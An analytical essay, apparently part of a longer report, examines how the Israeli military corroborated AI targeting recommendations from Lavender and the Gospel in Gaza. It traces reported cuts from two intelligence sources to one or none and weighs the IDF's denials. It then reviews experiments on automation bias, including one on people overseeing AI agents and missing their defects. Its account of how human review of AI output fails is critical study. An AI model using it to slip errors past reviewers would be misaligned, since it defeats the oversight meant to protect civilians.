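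Those soldiers had identified a real gap, because the photographs can show that the man in the house is the man in the database but not that he belongs there. Someone listed by mistake would still match his own picture. But if B. is right that most errors came from phones that had changed hands, comparing faces could catch many of them before a strike.

Phone and address records can be circular in a similar way. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described a common way of finding militants. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's recorded home address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information.

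Suppose the database links a phone to a Hamas member at his family's address, but he moved out last year and left the phone with his brother. The phone is at that address every night, so the software finds a match. The phone record and the address both come from one outdated entry, so they don't corroborate each other. According to Kingsley, Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to the calls after a match to check whether they had found the wanted man. This could add new evidence, because a listener might notice that the voice is wrong or hear the speaker called by another name.

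A second source adds less if the analyst reads it only in machine translation. *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, an Associated Press investigation by Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025), cites an Israeli intelligence officer as saying that the military uses Microsoft Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts can then check the results against the military's own targeting systems, or the other way round. But another officer said that Lavender's ranking also draws on intercepted calls, so the two systems may agree because both contain the same call.

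An officer told the Associated Press about one such mistake. The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher also means "payment", and the translation software chose the wrong meaning. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer, who happened to be there, caught the error, which could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. A second analyst reading the same Hebrew text would probably have repeated the mistake. Listening to the recording could have revealed what the conversation was about, but playing the audio took an extra step. The IDF says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, but that rule guards against mistranslation only if the officer goes back to the Arabic.

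### When commanders cannot see where a finding came from

A commander can spot circular confirmation only by knowing where each piece of intelligence came from. The Post investigation in the NZ Herald found that Israeli analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the data behind it. But the reports for senior commanders left out this information, and one former senior official said "everything was treated as the same".

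Counting the same evidence twice can greatly distort a commander's judgement. Suppose Lavender flags a man, with odds of 9 to 1 that the flag is correct. An intercepted call with a likelihood ratio of 10 then supports the flag, raising the odds to 90 to 1. If the same call also appears as a finding in a software report, the commander may multiply by 10 again and arrive at 900 to 1. The commander would then expect about one error in 900 such strikes, when the true figure is about one in 90.

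This could also affect the judgement of whether an attack is proportionate, because a commander who overestimates the certainty of a target may accept more risk to the people around it. Labelling findings as "AI" or "human" would only partly solve the problem, because an analyst may write a report entirely from software output, and a program may have flagged a person because of an informant's tip. The commander needs to know which original intercept, photograph or informant each finding rests on, so as to count two findings from the same source only once.

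### What units accepted as proof

At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification varied by unit. The table below combines their accounts with those in the Post and Abraham's report. It ranks verification practices roughly by how much each would change the odds that a person belonged to an armed group.

| What officers accepted | Who described it | What it adds to the software's flag |
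|---|---|---|
| Overhearing the person discuss their own role in Hamas's military wing | Some officers, in Kingsley | Direct evidence of membership |
| Two pieces of human-derived intelligence | Two people, in the NZ Herald | Strong evidence if their origins differ |
| One piece of human-derived intelligence | The same two people | Useful evidence if it did not contribute to the flag |
| A face matched to a picture in Lavender's database | One soldier, in the NZ Herald | Evidence of identity, none of membership |
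| A check that the person was male | Abraham's sources and one person in the NZ Herald | Removes women listed by mistake |
| Being listed in Lavender | Three officers, in Kingsley | Nothing |

Overheard talk ranks first partly because it can identify a member even after the most common error B. described, in which a militant gives his phone to someone else. If the new user is heard discussing his own part in the military wing, the file has the wrong name, but the person using the phone is still a member. Mistakes are still possible because people boast, joke and talk about things they did years ago.

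Such a strict test also misses most members, because few fighters are likely to describe their role on a phone that Israel can tap. If it confirmed only 20 percent of the members on the list of 37,000 and 0.5 percent of the non-members, its likelihood ratio would be 40, and fewer than one in 300 of the people it confirmed would be non-members. But it would leave 26,640 members unconfirmed, which helps explain why units under pressure to find thousands of low-ranking fighters would prefer a looser test.

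The last practice in the table involves no corroboration. The IDF told Kingsley that it was never military policy to treat a person as confirmed because Lavender listed him, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. To do that, a superior would have to know that Lavender was the only basis for the target. The reports that the Post's sources described would not have shown this, though officers lower in the chain may have seen more. Witnesses and the IDF also disagree about how often units skipped the second source.

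### The exam list

Weak evidence can enter many files at once, as in a case an Israeli intelligence officer described to the Associated Press. The system had identified high school students as potential militants. An Excel spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles, titled "finals" in Arabic, listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza.

The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files. If he had not caught the mistake, the system could have wrongly flagged them as militants. This is one person's account, and he did not say that anyone had been attacked because of the list. He also worried that young officers, some under 20, would jump to conclusions when they had to find targets quickly.

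A single misread document could thus have produced a thousand errors. An army that relies on an average error rate could miss this risk, because the average may look stable until one bad file enters the system. A random sample taken the week before the file entered would not reveal the errors it caused.

Some second sources would probably have made things worse. The students lived in the same area, and many would have known one another and exchanged calls. A program that looked for links between people on the list would have found plenty, and an analyst might have taken the students for an armed cell. School records or a call to a teacher would have shown that they were students.

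In this case, though, opening the first source was enough, so the officer didn't need a second. Corroboration cannot replace an analyst's check of whether the original evidence supports the software's interpretation. Abraham's sources said that after the army approved Lavender's lists, it no longer required officers to examine the raw intelligence behind them. An officer who followed that practice would have had no reason to open the spreadsheet.

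### Maven's recognition scores

The same arithmetic applies to object-recognition software, which has often been a much weaker first source. Military Times reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and describe older models.

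Earlier versions did worse. The first models sent to Somalia in 2017 were wrong in more than half of their detections, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview, Manson described a similar problem at the start of the war in Ukraine. The models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, so American staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight.

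The 60 percent figure describes the recognition models, which are one input to the Maven Smart System, but people often mistakenly quote it as the accuracy of the whole system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the models are separate from the platform, which displays their detections alongside other intelligence and lets people validate them. CSIS reports that by all accounts the platform's performance has improved dramatically since a 2023–2024 exercise series, but it gives no newer score for the models. Manson said in March 2026 that a proper public debate would need concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

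The old scores still show why the number of sources an analyst needs should depend on how reliable the first one is. Suppose a score of 60 percent means that the software correctly identifies 60 of every 100 objects it flags. The odds that a flag is right are then 1.5 to 1. Confirmation from an independent source with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 15 to 1, so about 6 percent of the confirmed flags are wrong. If only 30 percent of the original flags are right, about 19 percent of those confirmed by the same source are wrong. A rule that always requires one more source would therefore be much less safe in a dust storm, when the software is less accurate, than on a clear day.

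An analyst also can't rely on the software's confidence rating to set the starting odds. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said in 2021 that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent, according to Military Times. He said it had been trained on the wrong data. An analyst who believed the rating and then found a good second source would expect an error rate of about 1 percent, when the true rate would be 23 percent.

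A weak detector can still be a useful second source for people if it makes different mistakes from theirs. Kraus recounts that during one raid, an early Maven model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Whitworth, the admiral who oversaw Maven, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of data.

The Maven Smart System has many such layers, but they aren't necessarily independent of one another. If a farmer has covered a water tank with a tarpaulin, ten cameras may all show something that looks like a missile launcher, and the tenth picture will add almost nothing to the first nine. A radar reading might help, and so might an hour of watching who comes to use the tank.

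## How the requirement was cut in Gaza: two sources, one, none

Gathering evidence independent of the software takes time, and from the first day of the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had far less time for each target. The pre-war rule required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. People who served in the war say some units soon accepted one piece, and within weeks some were attacking people without any. The IDF denies that this was its policy.

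### A longer list and an empty target bank

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the Israeli military leadership issued an order that greatly widened the list of permitted targets. Kingsley's New York Times team, which verified the order with officers who knew its content, reports that it let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. Lookouts could now be targeted too, as could money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. The IDF acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed after the attack.

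In earlier wars, the army was prepared to kill only a few dozen senior operatives in their homes. Abraham's sources said that before approving such a target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of the military wing, find his address and phone number, and learn when he was home, a process they called "incrimination". After October 7, officers would have had to do this for tens of thousands of people about whom the army knew little. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives and didn't know who they were. The order therefore mostly added people on whom analysts had few existing files to check a recommendation against.

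The target bank could not meet the demand for long. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, written for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet exchange about two days into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, said the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets." The account is second-hand, but it fits what 11 officers and officials told Kingsley, that the air force used up much of the bank within days. In earlier wars the bank had held hundreds of militants and locations, but the air force was now striking about 750 targets a day.

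Two people told the Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the military used the Gospel to refill its target bank and keep the campaign going without interruption. Analysts still had to vet the software's recommendations, but were under pressure to do so quickly. Five officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. remembered people shouting at his unit to bring more targets.

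Measuring output by a daily number of targets rewards analysts for proposing them. An analyst who spends four hours finding out that a flagged man drives an ambulance has prevented a mistake but adds nothing to the day's total. The mood after the attack also discouraged careful checking. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about military protocol, though some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Five senior officers described the prevailing attitude with the same slang phrase, *harbu darbu*, which means attacking an enemy without restraint.

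Time pressure varied between units. Officials told Kingsley that several elite units had more time to find a small number of senior Hamas leaders. Most intelligence units, particularly those in infantry divisions preparing to invade Gaza, had very little time to build a much longer list, made up mainly of low-ranking militants. These militants, on whom there was the least intelligence, therefore also got the shortest checks.

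### The hours available for each target

The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the target centre in the early days of the war. Many of its analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, which took from three minutes to five hours each. If all 300 had worked eight-hour shifts and done nothing else, they would have had 2,400 hours a day, enough to vet 480 targets at five hours each or 48,000 at three minutes each.

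Elliott wrote that Lavender's 37,000 names might have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to study each one. The table shows how long the whole centre would have needed to study them all.

| Time spent on each name | Total hours | Days of work for 300 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 185,000 | 77 |
| One hour | 37,000 | 15 |
| Three minutes | 1,850 | Less than one |
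| 20 seconds | 206 | Less than a tenth of one |

The army would have needed about 1,650 analysts to spend five hours checking each name within two weeks. The real shortage was probably smaller, because the army had other intelligence staff outside the centre and the names didn't all arrive at once. But a commander who wanted the whole list ready by the end of October still had to accept a much quicker check or a much shorter list.

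Checking targets also takes the right skills, as well as time. A data scientist can improve Lavender's scores, but only someone who understands Arabic well is likely to notice from a call that the speaker is the wrong man. Three people told the Post that before the war Unit 8200 had cut Arabic-language specialists as it reorganised around engineering. One of them said that by October 7, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier.

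The pace of the bombing doesn't fully explain the shortest checks. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The centre's 2,400 daily staff hours would have allowed about five and a half hours for each. The staff can't have spent their time this way, because they also examined recommendations that never led to a strike, and other units and earlier years' work supplied many of the targets. But a staff of that size could apparently have given real attention to much of what the air force hit, though it could not have done the same for everyone the army wanted to be able to hit.

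B.'s account supports this. He told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens of these checks a day. If "dozens" meant 60, the checks took 20 minutes in total, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each person. He may have had plenty of other work, but he doesn't describe running out of time. He took 20 seconds because he only had to establish that the target was male.

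### From two pieces of intelligence to one

In the first reported cut, at the start of the war, the requirement for corroborating a Lavender prediction fell from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one, two people familiar with the work told the Post. They described a change to a rule, which implies that someone with authority made it, but the Post does not identify that person or cite a written order.

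Another person familiar with the work thought this first step was reasonable. The person said officers "cut the work in half - which is okay, because it's war", but objected that they then "sometimes cut all the work".

The earlier illustration with 37,000 names supports that distinction. An army that drops from two independent sources to one accepts about one more mistaken target in every hundred, but can confirm many more of the real militants. Dropping from one source to none adds about nine more mistaken targets in every hundred.

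All of this depends on the one remaining piece being independent of Lavender's data. Under the two-piece rule, an analyst could count one worthless piece and still have a good one. With only one piece required, a note copied from an old database entry would be enough to complete the file. Speed makes this more likely, because an analyst with five hours can ask an informant's handler a question and wait for the answer, while one with three minutes can only look at what is already in the file.

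### From one to none

All three investigations describe the second cut, but their accounts differ. Abraham's sources describe a decision from above. About two weeks into the war, after the sample check that put Lavender's accuracy at 90 percent, the army approved adopting the program's lists automatically. From then on, the sources said, if Lavender marked someone as a Hamas militant, officers were in effect to treat that as an order and had no duty to find out why.

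For supposed junior militants, the one remaining check was that the target was a man. Officers assumed that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so they took any woman Lavender marked to be a probable mistake. B. said that his unit did fuller checks at first but later relied on the program and confirmed only the target's sex, usually by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

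The 20 seconds in B.'s account covered only this check of the person's sex. Permission to bomb still depended on a separate look at the expected harm to civilians, a condition that later commentators often omit. A tech journalist quoted in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) wrote that Israel "approved kills in 20 seconds" in Gaza, treating one officer's estimate of one step as the army's standard for the entire process.

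The person who told the Post that officers had cut the work in half also said that "at certain times" the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This claim is narrower than Abraham's because it leaves open how long those periods lasted and which units they affected. A soldier told the Post that checks were missed for a different reason, which was that soldiers in the Gaza division, which is responsible for the border with Gaza, were poorly trained in the technology and sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

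Three officers among Kingsley's witnesses said some units accepted a Lavender listing as confirmation, while others required an overheard admission of membership. A man's chance of being wrongly attacked could therefore depend on which unit received his name.

Some of the officers defended the missing check. One told Abraham that a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but a junior militant wasn't, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". He accepted that this meant attacking some people by mistake. B. trusted the program's statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His point has some force, since a grieving analyst may well see militants everywhere. But that is a reason to have someone else review the evidence, which the protocol he described didn't require.

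Other parts of the work remained painstaking. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of a documentary that Abraham co-directed, recounts how soldiers used children's overheard words to confirm that a targeted father was at home. This corroborates only the target's location. A civil defence worker whom Lavender had flagged by mistake would also be at home with his children, and the better the army became at finding him there, the more likely it would be to kill him.

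The IDF could also establish who a person was when it chose to. In Ynet's *'The mission will be completed'*, members of a small unit that hunts the October 7 attackers describe their work on Ahmed Shaer, who appears in a widely seen video pushing an Israeli hostage away from his partner. Before the strike, they spent about 10 months tying him to the event and narrowing down where he lived, finally to the room where he slept. No army could do this for 37,000 people, but the case shows that the level of proof depended on how much the army cared about getting a particular person.

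### The army's denials

The IDF's replies address several claims and are stronger against some than others. The IDF said generally that analysts must examine every target independently, and it told Kingsley that officers always verified what the automated systems produced. On Lavender, it said that accepting a listing as confirmation was never policy and that superiors would have stepped in.

Kingsley's three officers described what happened in certain units, so their testimony is compatible with the denial of a policy. The statement that superiors would have stepped in is a direct answer to the officers, but it is a prediction. It would be much more convincing with examples of superiors overruling analysts, and Kingsley reports none. Those superiors also belonged to a chain of command that was asking for more targets.

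Another defence rests on the later stages of approval. An Israeli military source described them in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, published in September 2026. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an intelligence officer who is not an analyst verifies it and decides whether to pass it on. Planners who took no part in that work then prepare the strike, legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan, and an operational commander approves it, rejects it or sends it back. New information can change the decision even after approval. Mimran and Dahan's account of the "target room" is broadly similar.

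If these stages worked as described, humans did examine the software's choices. Even B. describes a further examination after his own. But he says it dealt with civilian harm, and an estimate of how many neighbours were likely to die would not show whether the man himself belonged to Hamas. The reviewers could have caught an uncorroborated file by checking what the identification rested on and returning the file if it rested only on Lavender. The military source says they review the intelligence, but he does not say how many independent sources they expect to find.

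The same source was responding to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that the Guardian produced and whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In its first reaction, published on September 11, 2026, the IDF said nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities or even whether they had served. It issued a 10-page reply after a representative had seen the film. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports that the filmmakers say they verified the witnesses' identities, and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material.

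The IDF's longer reply made a more substantial objection, according to Fabian in *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'*: most of the interviewees knew only the limited, initial stages dealing with intelligence and had not seen how officers planned and approved strikes. The Guardian answered that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a hostile opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle, acknowledges this but asks whether those people made the film's gravest claims.

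That is a fair question about strikes that commanders supposedly approved with hundreds of expected deaths, but it matters much less for corroboration, which takes place in the initial stages. Intelligence staff are the best available witnesses to whether corroboration was done, because an analyst who never looked for a second source knows that he didn't, whatever happened to the file afterwards.

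### How many witnesses there really are

Not all 24 people interviewed in the film add to the case against Israeli corroboration practices. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that they speak about different things. One describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives, for example, and another describes soldiers burning homes. The film also draws on Abraham's earlier articles, so a claim that appears in both may rest on the same person.

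The witnesses in the three newspaper investigations are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who told the Post about the male-only check was also one of Abraham's six officers. If so, the two reports provide only one piece of evidence for the check. Kingsley's team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, which makes complete overlap unlikely, and the accounts differ enough in detail to suggest several people with different vantage points. The evidence is strongest for claims that many witnesses made within one investigation, such as those about the depleted target bank and the variation between units.

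Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how cadets use algorithmic advice, that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

Their only source for this is the Post investigation, which doesn't refute B. The Post reported checks lasting from three minutes to five hours, at least nine times as long as 20 seconds. But that range describes vetting at a centre that handled both buildings and people, and witnesses in the same article said that some attacks had no corroboration or only a check that the target was male. Different units could easily have worked at different speeds. B. also said that he chose to spend only seconds because the protocol required no more, not that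 he had no more time.

Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and the individual operator need not be biased. They are probably right about the cause, and B.'s testimony supports them. A much less sympathetic article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, also treats human decisions as central. The commanders chose what accuracy they would tolerate and which names they would strike at that accuracy.

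The following table gives the main claims, the people who made them and how well they stand up to the replies.

| Claim | Witnesses | After the replies |
|---|---|---|
| The air force used up much of the target bank within days | 11 officers and officials, in Kingsley | Well supported |
| Verification varied between units | At least eight officers, in Kingsley | Well supported; a denial of policy doesn't contradict it |
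| The requirement fell from two pieces of intelligence to one | Two people, in the NZ Herald | Probable, though no public order confirms it |
| Some units accepted a Lavender listing as confirmation | Three officers, in Kingsley | Probable as a local practice; the IDF says superiors would have stopped it |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Abraham's sources and one person in the NZ Herald | Probable for some units and periods; unproven for the whole army |
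| The check took about 20 seconds | One officer, in Abraham | Credible as an account of his own work, and no more than that |
| Some soldiers in the Gaza division corroborated nothing | One soldier, in the NZ Herald | Possible but thinly supported |

None of these witnesses can say how many strikes lacked corroboration. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that it had not been possible to document how far the military combined these tools with other intelligence. The share of uncorroborated strikes could have been small or large, and estimating it would require the target files.

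### An order, a shortcut or poor training

The testimony contains three explanations for the missing checks, each with different people responsible. The drop from two pieces of intelligence to one looks like an ordered change, since the witnesses describe a rule that applied beyond one team. The automatic adoption of Lavender's lists also looks ordered, if Abraham's sources are right. In these cases an analyst who checked less was following instructions, and the question is whether the commander who issued them had good reason to think further checks were not feasible.

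The units that accepted a listing as proof may have been taking a shortcut. An officer under pressure to produce a daily number of targets has a reason to do this without being told to. One of Abraham's sources described acting on his own initiative at a different step. When the number of attacks fell one day, he added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets came home. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

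The Post soldier blamed poor training, which would leave a file without corroboration even if nobody had ordered soldiers to skip it or deliberately taken a shortcut. A newly assigned soldier might see a high score beside a name and mistake it for the conclusion of an investigation. A clear two-source rule would not help much if nobody had explained to him that Lavender's score didn't count as a source.

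The accounts seem to conflict over whether there was one army-wide decision, because some units kept insisting on overheard admissions of membership. But Abraham's sources describe an approval to accept Lavender's lists, not a requirement, so commanders could still apply a stricter standard. The simplest reading that fits most of the testimony is that senior officers lowered the minimum, and units differed in how far above it they stayed. This would also explain how the IDF can deny a policy of relying on Lavender alone while officers remember having permission to do so, though only the orders themselves could settle the question.

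On that reading, senior commanders also bear much of the responsibility for the local shortcuts. They had widened the list to include tens of thousands of people and wanted results within days. A unit that kept to two sources would have produced far fewer targets than one that used fewer, and anyone comparing the daily totals would have thought it was doing a worse job.

### Whether the army restored the rule

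The most intense period was fairly short. Abraham wrote in his April 2024 report that the army was "no longer mass-generating junior human targets" to bomb in homes, a qualification that The Jewish Chronicle accuses his film of leaving out. In November 2023, the army began to require special permission for strikes on low-ranking militants that would endanger larger numbers of civilians. Kingsley reports that the army used an average of nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024.

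These changes reduced the pressure on analysts but did not in themselves restore the two-source rule. An officer who needs a general's permission to endanger 10 neighbours may prepare a more careful file, or may send one in which Lavender is still the only evidence that the target is a militant. No public account establishes whether the army went back to requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence.

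Its current public position sets a lower minimum. The military source in JNS said that AI systems cannot be "the sole basis for identifying a target". Taken literally, this forbids the practice that Kingsley's three officers described. But it would still let officers identify a target from an AI system's output and any one other piece of information, perhaps even one that had already contributed to the person's score. The statement also describes the rule in 2026, so it doesn't show what officers understood the rule to be in October 2023.

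Evidence from the later wars is weaker. For Lebanon, the most striking figure comes from a presentation by Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, about Tzayad, the army's digital command system. According to a slide, Tzayad detected 850,000 "real-time intel targets" on all fronts between October 7, 2023 and the end of 2025, about 1,000 a day. *850,000 Marked*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, as saying there was "no way" to assess that many properly for civilian harm.

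Elbit later said the figure reflected processed operational data and did not count enemy targets or strikes. The slide itself listed about 46,000 real-time strikes, roughly one for every 18 detections. If a drone records the same truck 20 times, the system might log 20 detections without anyone proposing to bomb it. The figure shows how much material the army's software now handles, but not how many sources an analyst needed before a strike in Lebanon.

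For Iran, critics have inferred a lack of checking from the choice of targets. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, said in March 2026 that Israel had bombed Police Park in Tehran, a place that has nothing to do with the police. According to Common Dreams, he concluded that AI had apparently picked it out as a government site and that nobody in Israel had bothered to check. If his description of the park is right, corroboration probably failed. But he had no witness inside the targeting process, and an analyst working by hand from a list of place names could have made the same mistake.

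## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's mistakes

B., the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, checked only that the target was male, so he had little chance of noticing that a man was a civilian. Other reviewers look at the evidence behind a recommendation. Experiments with army cadets, pathologists and members of the public have measured how often such reviewers notice a mistake.

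A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the reviewer could have seen the error. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Either can kill civilians, including when a machine correctly classifies an aircraft or a building as not a target and the reviewer approves the strike anyway.

### The West Point experiment

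Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and taken part in an identical experiment in 2022.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features obscured. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely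 hidden and nobody could verify the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of the 516 counted trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). The AI was right in about half of these trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The rates therefore roughly double, to 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, in a regression that includes only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

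The other 92 percent of the AI's errors probably include some that cadets did not catch, because they had made the same error before they saw the advice. These cadets had no reason to change their answer, and the study's scoring would count them as having correctly rejected the advice. In a targeting office, an analyst in the same position would confirm a wrong target.

The figures on algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the counted trials and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds would have included it. The researchers counted 516 trials for the cadets, and the total would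 have been well below that if they had left out the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

A rough correction is possible if first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds, when cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent.

| Estimate for the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct AI advice after a wrong first answer | About half the time | About four times in five |
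| Followed wrong AI advice after a right first answer | About one time in 10 | About one time in three |

By this estimate, the cadets did better in both respects, but the published figures show no difference in aversion. The timed rounds were harder than practice, so the true shares could be quite different.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their regression, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers (45 percent of those invited) and took the test three years after the public did.

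The comparison group came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow this pattern, one who has had a brief introduction to a targeting tool could be more prone to automation bias than one who has had none. The evidence about experts is thin, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

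### Trusting a system with a good record

The West Point researchers described some advisers as extensively trained and tested, and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time after hearing from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent after hearing from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate for both levels of testing, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

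Kahn and colleagues view this favourably, since West Point teaches cadets to trust a system only as far as its performance justifies. In the experiment, though, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description did not predict accuracy. Cadets who gave more weight to the adviser described as well tested were relying on a claim they could not check. Officers who relied on Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure were in a similar position, unless they knew how the staff had checked the sample.

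When a system is usually right, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 50 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

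*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found signs that alertness fades quickly. Some of the agents' work contained defects that nothing drew attention to. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the effect suggestive.

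If reviewers in general become more alert just after an error, the effect would rarely help someone reviewing a list that is 90 percent accurate. With the errors scattered at random, only about one in ten would come straight after another. The reviewer would also have to notice the first error, and an analyst who approves the wrong man may never find out.

### Advice about whether to kill

People deferred to a machine far more often in two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, then showed them eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed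 with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, 423 people online reversed theirs 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Participants reversed nearly as often for a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box (65.1 percent) as for a talking humanoid robot (67.9 percent).

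Participants who kept their first answer had been about 66 percent confident in it, while those who switched had been about 49 percent confident, so they were not obeying the robot blindly. Switching could be reasonable. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time would expect it to be right in about 61 percent of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. Participants' mistake was in judging the robot's accuracy, and they received no feedback that could have corrected it.

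The symbol had also disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could not look again. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, which requires that the person could have seen the error. They are better evidence of what happens when an analyst has a recommendation and a vague memory but no file to check. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

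### What time pressure does to a reviewer

Experiments that vary the time available give mixed results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown. The researchers scored an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing.

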